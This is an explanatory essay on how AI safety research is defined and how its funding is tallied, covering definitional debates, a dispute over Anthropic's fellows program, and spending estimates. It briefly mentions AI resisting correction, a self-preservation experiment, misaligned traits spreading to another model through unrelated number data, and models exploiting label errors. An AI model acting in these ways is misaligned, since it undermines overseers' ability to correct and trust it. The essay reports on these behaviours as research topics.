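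The two broad positions differ over the role of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regret the growing tendency to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to return to its engineering roots. A researcher who proves properties of aircraft software would fit either definition, but a historian of surveillance would fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's much better.

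A follow-up study shows how hard it is to avoid drawing a boundary between safety and ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. Because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, they added papers from 35 laboratories and other researchers to their earlier collection. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences, one of which has fairness in its name. A fairness paper from either conference therefore counted as ethics, whatever its methods.

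They found that ethics papers focused on injustice and harms already happening, and safety papers on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work together on such problems without pretending to agree about everything. They also left out safety research tied to one application, giving electrical grids as an example, although NSF had counted a power grid project among its first safety awards.

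### The case for a narrow definition

On the narrower view, only work aimed at catastrophic harm or alignment failures should count as safety research. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 competition came close to this view by restricting eligibility to research on AGI, though a funder can restrict its own grants without claiming that other work isn't safety research.

The best argument for the narrow view is that the problems it covers may be irreversible and are neglected. If a bank's software treats some borrowers unfairly, auditors can discover it, a court can order compensation and the bank can replace the software, but an AI system that resisted correction might be impossible to fix. Banks and carmakers also have commercial and legal reasons to pay for fair and reliable software, so a safety funder can do more good where those reasons are weakest. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh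 gives this argument some support. Undesirable behavior was the rarest of its eight categories, so research on it would get little money if grants followed the existing literature.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh answer that the technical problems overlap. Researchers apply some of the same ideas, including resistance to adversaries and accepting correction, to both present systems and hypothetical advanced ones. A narrow rule could exclude the work that turns out to matter most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object that the rule rejects projects because of the kind of harm they address, regardless of how much harm they would prevent.

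An advocate of the narrow view can reply that overlap is easy to claim, because almost any improvement in reliability might someday help with advanced AI. A funder who accepts that argument without further evidence has no basis for rejecting any applicant.

Ren and colleagues' findings are also a problem for the narrow view, because scores on common alignment tests follow capabilities more closely than scores on common bias tests do. Defenders of the narrow view can say that these alignment tests measure whether people like a chatbot's answers, which has little to do with whether an advanced system would pursue the wrong goals. Ren and colleagues partly agree, writing that if dangerous alignment failures will persist in more capable models, current tests do not capture them.

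Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if the definition of safety research is kept separate from what a particular funder wants to support. A cancer charity can turn down heart research without denying that it is medicine. Similarly, a funder worried about catastrophe could reject a fairness project as irrelevant to its purpose and still call it safety research. Some of the dispute would remain, because the label also affects whom governments consult and which grants people count as safety spending.

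The status of each kind of research then depends on which definition a reader accepts:

| | Separable from capabilities | Aims to reduce harm from AI | Aims at catastrophe or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | Yes for jailbreaks and tiny computed changes, no for naturally hard inputs | Yes, if preventing harm is the purpose | Sometimes, as when a jailbreak could reveal how to make a weapon |
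| **Verification** | Not tested | Yes, if preventing harm is the purpose | Only with a plausible link to advanced systems |
| **Fairness research** | Yes on several common tests | Yes | Rarely |

If a fairness group won a safety grant for its existing research, someone using the narrow definition of safety research would see obvious relabeling, while someone using the broad definition would think the group had described its work accurately.

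### The dispute over Anthropic's fellows program

The same disagreement arose in August 2025 over a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The fellowship offers money and mentors to bring more people into AI safety and alignment research, including engineers who are unsure how to enter the field. One of the fellows' projects that Anthropic highlights is about how a model can pass on its traits through seemingly unrelated data. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way.

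When an Anthropic employee encouraged people on an online forum to apply, a critic replied that two papers from the previous round were not mainly about safety. Other participants put the round's output at six papers. A defender did not directly dispute the criticism. They described one-sixth of the output as not primarily about safety and another sixth as useful for both safety and capabilities, and considered this a good ratio.

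The first paper, "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute," shows that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason about it for longer. Its alignment section includes an experiment on self-preservation, but the critic thought most of the paper wasn't about alignment. The defender answered that the paper came from a long-running line of research with strong ties to safety. The defender added that projects often change direction, and that the fellows couldn't reasonably be expected to leave interesting results unpublished.

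The critic objected more strongly to the second paper, "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models." It presents a way to train a model on tasks without giving it correct answers, and its abstract mentions better training of the most advanced models. This seemed to the critic like one of the most useful things a capabilities researcher could study.

Supporters pointed out that the method improved truthfulness and made models more helpful and harmless. The critic replied that the truthfulness test mainly measures factual knowledge, as Ren and colleagues also found. The test of helpfulness and harmlessness consisted almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle, which no ordinary model would answer dangerously.

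Supporters also classed the paper as scalable oversight. One participant argued that people cannot reliably label very hard tasks, and that a model trained on unreliable labels may learn to exploit the errors in them. The participant said the new method might avoid this by drawing out knowledge already in the model, provided that it leads the model to extend good behavior from easy tasks to hard ones in the natural way. The participant found the argument fairly plausible but called that last assumption "sketchy." The critic thought the argument failed because the method rewards answers for agreeing with one another, and a model with bad goals can be perfectly consistent. The critic added that, by this standard, any technique that let AI help train better AI would count as safety research.

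The defender of the ratio also estimated that capabilities received about 30 times as much investment as safety, and argued that a few dual-use papers would therefore make little difference. The critic replied that a program that calls itself AI safety should tell applicants that they might spend their fellowship on something else.

Other participants doubted that anyone could learn much from the count. A few papers usually account for most of a program's value, and they are hard to identify soon after publication. One person remembered several "just capabilities" projects at MATS, another mentorship program for safety researchers, but had no figures. A fellowship can also succeed as training even if the first paper is off topic, and the Anthropic employee described the program as perhaps the company's main source of recruits for safety jobs.

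The argument became more heated when the critic asked whether this was a central example of safetywashing. The critic later added that the researchers had probably not done it deliberately. A defender distinguished two meanings of the word. In one, a company's desire for good publicity leads to fake research, or to research on safety themes by people who mostly do not care about the danger. In the other, which comes from Ren and colleagues, developers advertise a test as a measure of safety although it largely tracks capabilities. The defender argued that the first meaning required intent, so "accidental safetywashing" made no more sense than accidental first-degree murder, and thought that neither meaning fitted the program.

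An opponent rejected the comparison, arguing that companies accused of greenwashing, the environmental practice that safetywashing is named after, rarely plan to deceive anyone. People find sincere reasons for doing what their employer rewards. The opponent thought outsiders should be as suspicious of safety research at a leading AI company as they would be of cigarette safety research at a tobacco company, and should be free to raise the possibility of bias without a special burden of proof.

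Someone who knew several of the papers' authors considered the word a personal attack and said the authors cared about safety. In this person's view, the papers were probably beneficial, and if they were not, the simplest explanation was that the authors had made a mistake. Unlike scientists hired by a tobacco firm, many of the supervisors had belonged to the safety community before joining the company. The opponent replied that good intentions at the start of a career offer limited protection against billions of dollars in incentives.

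Ren and colleagues write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety" to present capability gains as safety progress, "intentionally or not." A critic can therefore identify safetywashing in their sense by examining the test behind a claim, without proving intent. The opponent's usage requires more evidence, because it applies to work that the company's incentives explain better than concern about risk does. To show that, a critic would need to know what the same researchers would have studied elsewhere, and the opponent conceded that this kind of bias is generally hard to judge.

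## What the funding totals counted

In the best-known totals of AI safety spending, whether a grant counted depended mostly on who received it and how the recipient described the work. A relabeled project would therefore have counted in full, while useful research by someone who never mentioned safety would have been left out.

### The tally for 2014 to 2017

The most detailed early total comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which Seb Farquhar compiled for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. It appeared two months before Open Philanthropy published its concern about projects that were about safety in name only. The table below combines three small categories and gives amounts in millions of dollars. The full table is in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum.

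| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University technical research** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| **Company technical research** | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| **Nonprofit technical research** | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **Strategy** | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| **Ethics, outreach and rationality training** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| **Published total** | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

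The often-quoted $9.09 million is Farquhar's forecast for 2017, which he called "a very loose guess". The entries for that year add up to $0.03 million less. He had no 2017 accounts for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization, and left its row open. His charts include an assumed $1 million for it, which raises the total by about a tenth and explains most of the difference between $9.09 million and the $10.5 million they show.

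Farquhar set out to count the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 almost all of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2016 he found more than 50 organizations with safety programs. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field had pointed out to him. If only some of an organization's projects met these criteria, he estimated the share.

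Almost all of the $1.22 million for technical research at universities in 2016 came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Farquhar sorted these projects by their abstracts and counted the grants at face value, with no deduction for work that might be only loosely relevant or might have happened anyway. He assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. André Platzer's $200,000 therefore added $74,000 to the total for 2016 and $62,000 to the forecast for 2017, although his group's first-year paper continued its earlier research.

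Farquhar left out near-term AI policy and people who worked on verification, control, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. He accepted that some of this research might prove relevant, but found it much harder to judge and to price. Whether a project counted could thus depend on who had paid for it. Stefano Ermon's safety grant was counted, but an NSF grant with nearly the same description would probably not have been.

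Relabeled technical research at universities could have inflated the 2016 total by no more than the $1.22 million in the table's first row, which was 19 percent of the total. If half of that money had gone to projects worthless to AI safety, removing them would have lowered the total by about 9 percent. University projects on strategy, ethics and outreach are in other rows. Relabeling could have badly distorted the picture of technical research at universities without much affecting the overall total, because companies, nonprofits and strategy groups accounted for most of the spending.

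Company spending was probably a larger source of error. Farquhar estimated from conversations how much time researchers spent on safety, and priced each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He thought Google DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016. Several important researchers had recently moved to companies from nonprofits and universities, and he warned that such a move could raise the recorded cost of one person's work about tenfold. If someone who had cost a nonprofit $30,000 a year joined OpenAI and continued the same research, the total would rise by $270,000.

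### The figure of $50 million

In 2019, 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, gave a round figure of less than $50 million a year for spending on AI safety "or" work on global catastrophic biological risks, such as engineered pandemics. It is unclear whether the limit applied to each field or to both together. A reader who takes the figure to cover AI safety alone may therefore overestimate how much 80,000 Hours thought was spent on that field.

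Three years later, 80,000 Hours published a figure for AI alone. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton estimated that people had spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, compared with billions on making AI more capable. The article's summary names no organizations or grants, so readers can't tell from it whether he counted university projects in full.

Hilton explained his count of people in more detail. He estimated that around 300 worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, about two-thirds of them on technical research. He did not count his own time writing about AI or people still training for a safety career. In a footnote, he gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500 people and says that deciding whether a research agenda is about AI safety in particular takes judgment.

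The two estimates fit together reasonably well, since $50 million divided among 300 people is about $167,000 each. Among 1,500 people, it would be only $33,000 each, too little to pay most researchers' salaries. If the true headcount was near the top of Hilton's range, either many of those people worked on safety part-time or the $50 million left out much of their funding, perhaps including the salaries of university researchers paid mainly by governments.

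Hilton's figure of $50 million is more than seven times Farquhar's $6.56 million from four years earlier, but some of that apparent growth in spending may come from differences in what they counted. Farquhar added up individual budgets under a stated definition, while Hilton gave an overall estimate, and nobody has shown that they would have included the same projects.

Timing can also change such comparisons. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes as focused on AI safety and other security risks. Counting awards would put all $55 million in 2019, exceeding the $50 million limit with one grant, while counting spending would put about $11 million in each year. Metaculus' forecasting question *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in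 their focus area* (2021) records $64.1 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from advanced AI in 2021. These are also awards, so they cannot be compared directly with Hilton's estimate of spending the year before.

### Leech's estimate of unlabeled research

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quoted both Farquhar's $9.09 million and 80,000 Hours' $50 million and argued they were too low because they missed relevant research outside the effective altruism community. He reasoned that the dedicated AI safety field was small compared with even a single academic specialty, that some capabilities research helps make present systems safe, and that some research on present systems will help with advanced ones. If so, a tiny fraction of ordinary computer science might equal everything the dedicated field produced.

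Leech counted people instead of money. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then used four percentages to calculate the share of their work that was relevant:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Leech wrote that none of the percentages was obvious. The values in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
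|---|---|---|
| ***C*** | Share of AI research that is about capabilities | 90% |
| ***S*** | Share of AI research that is about the safety of present systems | 2% |
| ***CS*** | Share of capabilities research that also helps present safety | 5% |
| ***SL*** | Share of present safety research that also helps with advanced systems | 10% |

Capabilities research contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.45 percent, and research on present safety contributes 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. Together they make up 0.65 percent of the field, or the equivalent of 546 full-time people using Leech's lower figure of 84,000 academics.

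Leech then discounted the total heavily, assuming that academic work in neighboring areas was 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI. This reduces the 546 people to the equivalent of about 109. For comparison, he cited a review of safety research in 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to the effective altruism community. The invented values would make the two groups about equal. Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated one.

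He made several choices that lowered his estimate. He counted only technical computer science, left out companies, and ignored advantages of universities such as experienced supervisors and influence on policy. He also placed safety researchers who worked at universities, perhaps a third of the dedicated field, on the effective altruism side to avoid counting them twice. But he was highly confident only that the academic contribution was notable, and had low confidence in the numbers. After reading the comments, he wrote that he thought "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

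The result depends heavily on *SL*, the percentage that multiplies both parts of the formula. Changing it from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the academic contribution from 109 people to 11, while changing it to 50 percent raises the contribution to 546. Supporters of narrow and broad definitions of AI safety disagree about whether research on present systems helps with advanced ones. The calculation cannot settle their dispute because it assumes an answer to that question.

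The commenters mostly disputed this link. One agreed that there was some overlap but doubted that most of the areas Leech listed mattered much for alignment. Leech's list included parts of fairness research and methods for letting people take back control of a system. The same commenter added that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities employ many people to study animals, even though some of what they learn is relevant to it.

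Another commenter gave about 30 percent weight to Leech being roughly right, but thought alignment probably needed focused attention from people who were trying to solve it. This commenter guessed that the dedicated field did about 70 percent of the valuable work. With the invented values above, that would require a discount of about 91 percent instead of 80 percent. Leech replied that he had used headcounts because they were easier to find, and asked whether anyone had reviewed contributions to alignment in a way that would allow a better measure.

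As a rough check, Leech had listed nine useful ideas from academic research. The commenter pointed out that these had taken two decades to appear, yet Leech thought two results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone were more important than any of them. Leech answered that the nine were examples he had happened to come across. A fair comparison would require searching both bodies of research equally hard.

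A third objection was that researchers who work on a relevant topic without caring about the risks of advanced AI may choose questions that are easy to publish and miss the ones that matter for safety. The commenter who raised this thought it might reduce the value of the work by anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. The same reasoning applies to relabeled research, because a group that keeps its old questions did not choose them to address the funder's problem.

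One participant came close to alleging relabeling. Formal methods such as verification require a precise statement of what a system should do, and this person argued that nobody could yet write one for "aligned" or even for recognizing kittens. They added that applying formal methods to AI brought in money and prestige, and claimed to know people in France who had won AI-related funding for a project that was useless for AI. They gave no names or details, and their claim was about AI funding in general.

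Adding Leech's estimate to a total like Farquhar's would count some grantees twice. A commenter suggested the grantees of the 2015 competition as further examples of academics outside effective altruism with potentially relevant research. Farquhar's tally already included those grantees, and many of them would also fall within Leech's population of academic computer scientists.

### Adjusting a total

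A total of safety grants is too high if it includes irrelevant research relabeled as safety work, and too low if it misses relevant research funded under other labels. Suppose researchers spend $10 million on relevant work in a given year, and $4 million of that comes from safety grants, so a tally of those grants comes to $4 million. The next year, groups win safety grants for another $1 million of the existing relevant work and for $1 million of existing irrelevant work. The tally rises 50 percent to $6 million, although all the researchers are doing the same work as before.

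The relevant projects that changed their label actually brought the tally closer to the true $10 million. They made the growth rate misleading, but improved the estimate of how much relevant research existed. Only the irrelevant projects made that estimate worse. Someone who wants to know how much safety research exists should therefore adjust each project for relevance and include unlabeled work. Someone who wants to know what safety funders added should also adjust for additionality:

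adjusted total = sum over all grants of (amount × relevance × additionality)

A $200,000 grant for work that is 80 percent relevant, half of which would have happened anyway, contributes $200,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = $80,000 to the total. Nobody can measure relevance precisely as a percentage, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how much a total depends on people's opinions.

The 2015 competition is a convenient example because Open Philanthropy sorted many of the competition's projects by how promising they were. The next table assumes that the nine projects Open Philanthropy called promising and 23 others each received the average research grant of $160,000. Both sets of percentages are invented, and each lists relevance first and additionality second.

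| | Amount | Favorable assumptions | Skeptical assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine promising projects** | $1.44 million | 100% × 90% = $1.30 million | 80% × 70% = $0.81 million |
| **23 other projects** | $3.68 million | 80% × 70% = $2.06 million | 30% × 30% = $0.33 million |
| **Oxford research center** | $1.50 million | 100% × 60% = $0.90 million | 80% × 30% = $0.36 million |
| **Conferences and training** | $0.45 million | 80% × 80% = $0.29 million | 50% × 50% = $0.11 million |
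| **Total** | $7.07 million | $4.55 million | $1.61 million |

Under the favorable assumptions, 64 percent of the money remains in the total, compared with 23 percent under the skeptical ones. More than half of the difference comes from the 23 other projects, which have the least public information. An independent reader with access to the full proposals could narrow the range most by reviewing those projects first.

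These adjustments would change Farquhar's total for 2016 much less. Under his spending schedule, the competition's grants would have contributed about $2.06 million that year, excluding the Oxford center, which he treated separately. Adjusting only this money would lower his total from $6.56 million to about $5.85 million under the favorable assumptions and $4.96 million under the skeptical ones. A consistent analyst would also adjust the company and nonprofit budgets. To measure all relevant work, the analyst would also have to add the unlabeled research that Leech had in mind.

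Relevance should be multiplied by additionality for each grant before the results are added, because a funder's most relevant grants may be the ones that made the least difference. Suppose a funder makes two $100,000 grants. One supports fully relevant drone proofs that would have happened anyway, and the other makes possible a warehouse project with no bearing on safety. Average relevance and average additionality are both 50 percent, which suggests an adjusted total of $50,000, but the correct total is zero. The table above uses averages for each group, so it could contain the same error on a smaller scale.

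The formula also leaves out what a laboratory does with the money a safety grant frees up. It doesn't count a grant's contribution to the field's growth either, which was Open Philanthropy's main reason for supporting the 2015 competition.

### Money counted twice

A regrant can appear in the accounts of the original donor, the organization that passes the money on, and the researchers who spend it. For example, Open Philanthropy lists its $1,186,000 for the 2015 competition in its grants database, and the Future of Life Institute includes the same money in its total of $7.1 million. Adding the two funders' figures gives about $8.3 million, but grantees received only $7.1 million.

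The $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program could cause a larger error. NSF planned to award $20 million over two years. If that budget included the donation, as the arrangement suggests, a list with both figures would total $25 million and count the donation twice. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, presents the same risk today. Quinn reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* that OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the £27 million program.

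| | Contribution | Whole program | Sum of both figures | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2015 competition** | $1.2 million | $7.1 million | $8.3 million | 17% |
| **NSF program, as planned** | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million | 25% |
| **Alignment Project** | £5.6 million | £27 million | £32.6 million | 21% |

Double counting gets worse when money passes through more organizations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes Elon Musk's $10 million as a donation to the Future of Life Institute for regranting. Part of it went to the Oxford center, so an analyst could mistakenly count that money three times, as Musk's gift, as the institute's grant and as part of Oxford's budget. Farquhar listed the center only under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but he admitted that he might have missed other cases because the field had so much regranting.

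The safest method is to count money only where someone spends it on research. This is hard when funders combine their contributions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from leading AI developers and philanthropies, which makes grants to universities and other groups. The same money can be counted twice if a developer includes its contribution in its own safety spending and a university includes the grant in its research income. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces money for a nonprofit, and each funder may also publish its share. FAR.AI also planned to use the money for policy work and fellowships, so even the recipient's figure covers more than technical research.

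### Counting papers and people

Some analysts count publications instead of money. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. Its category includes robustness and fairness, so it covers much of the work that Farquhar left out and is close to what Leech's *S* is meant to measure. If 2 percent of Leech's 84,000 academics worked on safety in this sense, that would be 1,680 people, more than five times Hilton's estimate of 300. Shares of papers and shares of people are not the same, but most of the gap comes from how safety is defined.

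*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a narrower count. It includes only papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and it lists dozens over about two and a half years. This count leaves out nearly all fairness research, everything from universities, and work that companies do not publish. The unpublished work may matter more for safety at a company than the papers do.

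The two counts therefore measure different things, and neither can be worked out from the other. A count that includes fairness and robustness research is a reasonable guide to how much attention AI researchers give to harm in general, but it would be misleading as evidence that 2 percent of the field is trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Counts can also differ widely when the same people make them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's second collection of safety papers was more than four times as large as their first.

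Relabeling can inflate publication counts more easily than spending totals, because researchers can add a sentence about safety to any abstract, whereas relabeled work enters a spending total only after a successful funding application. If an analyst classifies papers by their titles and abstracts, a fashion for safety language will look like growth in safety research. Publication counts are less vulnerable in that they do not depend on who funded the work, so they include relevant papers by people who never sought safety money.

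Counts of organizations have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out groups that do safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers organizations that focus on safety research for highly capable AI or contribute significantly to it. One commenter thought it probably missed dozens of groups that did at least some safety work. Another noticed that growth seemed to be leveling off in 2025. The author attributed this to the date, since it was only September and the data did not yet include organizations founded later that year. University groups are especially easy to miss because a professor with two students working on safety has no separate organization to list.

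### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Farquhar's organization-by-organization tally for 2025 or 2026. The largest recent figure with a clear description is from Coefficient Giving, whose technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total is more than 17 times Farquhar's forecast for the entire field in 2017, but it counts one funder's awards for technical work, whereas Farquhar counted a year's spending by many organizations, including work on strategy and outreach.

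Spreading awards over time would reduce the figure considerably. If recipients spent half of each grant in the year of the award and half in the next, they would have spent about $102 million during 2025, with $23 million coming from the 2024 grants and $78.5 million from the 2025 grants. Many grants last longer than two years, which would reduce the figure further.

A broader label produces a larger and more varied total. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed all of these grants in one focus area:

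| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 |
| AI Chip Export Control Initiative, Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 |
| Improvements to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI | $70,000 |
| Prizes for an AI safety competition | $20,000 |
| Dashboard of AI's biological capabilities, SecureBio | $18,548 |

A funder worried about AI risk has good reasons to pay for all of these grants. Export controls could affect who can build powerful systems, and a hard mathematics test helps track how capable those systems are becoming. But a reader who took the focus area's total as spending on safety research would also be counting diplomacy and mathematics problems. This can happen without any relabeling, because the funder described each grant accurately.

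Government programs add money for kinds of research that earlier tallies would probably have excluded. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in which nine teams develop methods for giving quantitative safety guarantees. An Oxford team led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker will use PRISM, a set of verification tools, to check AI systems that analyze and automate business processes. Farquhar left out mainstream verification research done for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The ARIA program funds researchers from much the same tradition, but its stated aim is safety, so their work would probably count under his rules. A comparison of 2017 with 2025 would count the whole grant as growth, even though some research of this type existed in both years.

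The Alignment Project's £27 million is based on a much narrower definition than Coefficient Giving's $157 million, pays for projects lasting up to two years, and overlaps with other funders' totals. Adding the two would mix currencies, time periods and definitions, and would still leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

That omission has become more serious because, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety research is moving out of universities and into AI companies and well-funded nonprofits. Leech's case rested on universities being much larger than the dedicated field, so this shift makes it a weaker description of the present. Relabeled university grants also probably affect the overall total less than they would have if academia had kept its share. Companies have a similar classification problem in their own budgets, because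 a team that makes a chatbot more reliable could count as safety or as product development.

Commercial incentives add to the uncertainty. One of Leech's commenters had tested AI models in hospital radiology departments, where the models often failed on images unlike their training data. The team had to build extra models to catch unusual images and confirm that each scan showed the right part of the body. The commenter thought almost every company deploying machine learning faced such problems and had strong commercial reasons to solve them, and objected to how much safety money went to similar research. If that is right, some safety grants for robustness funded work that would mostly have happened without them, and every safety total omits a great deal of relevant robustness work because its sponsors call it quality control.

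### Federal climate spending

The US government had trouble with a similar total two decades ago. Its budget office reported that federal spending on climate change had risen from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Federal Reports on Climate Change Funding Should Be Clearer and More Complete* (2005) that it was unclear whether spending had changed as much as reported.

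The budget office had changed the format and content of its reports over the years. For some accounts, it had widened the definition of climate spending without specifying how. A program could therefore start to count as climate spending without any change in its work. Inflation also exaggerated the reported increase, which was 116 percent before adjusting for prices and 55 percent after.

This precedent concerns how officials classified existing programs and is not evidence that climate scientists relabeled their proposals. It shows that reclassification can increase a total without any action by applicants. The auditors recommended that the government explain such changes when it made them and publish a crosswalk, a table that matches the old categories with the new. An analyst could make a similar comparison for AI safety by calculating a 2025 total under both Farquhar's rules and current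 ones. The difference would be the growth that came from a wider definition.
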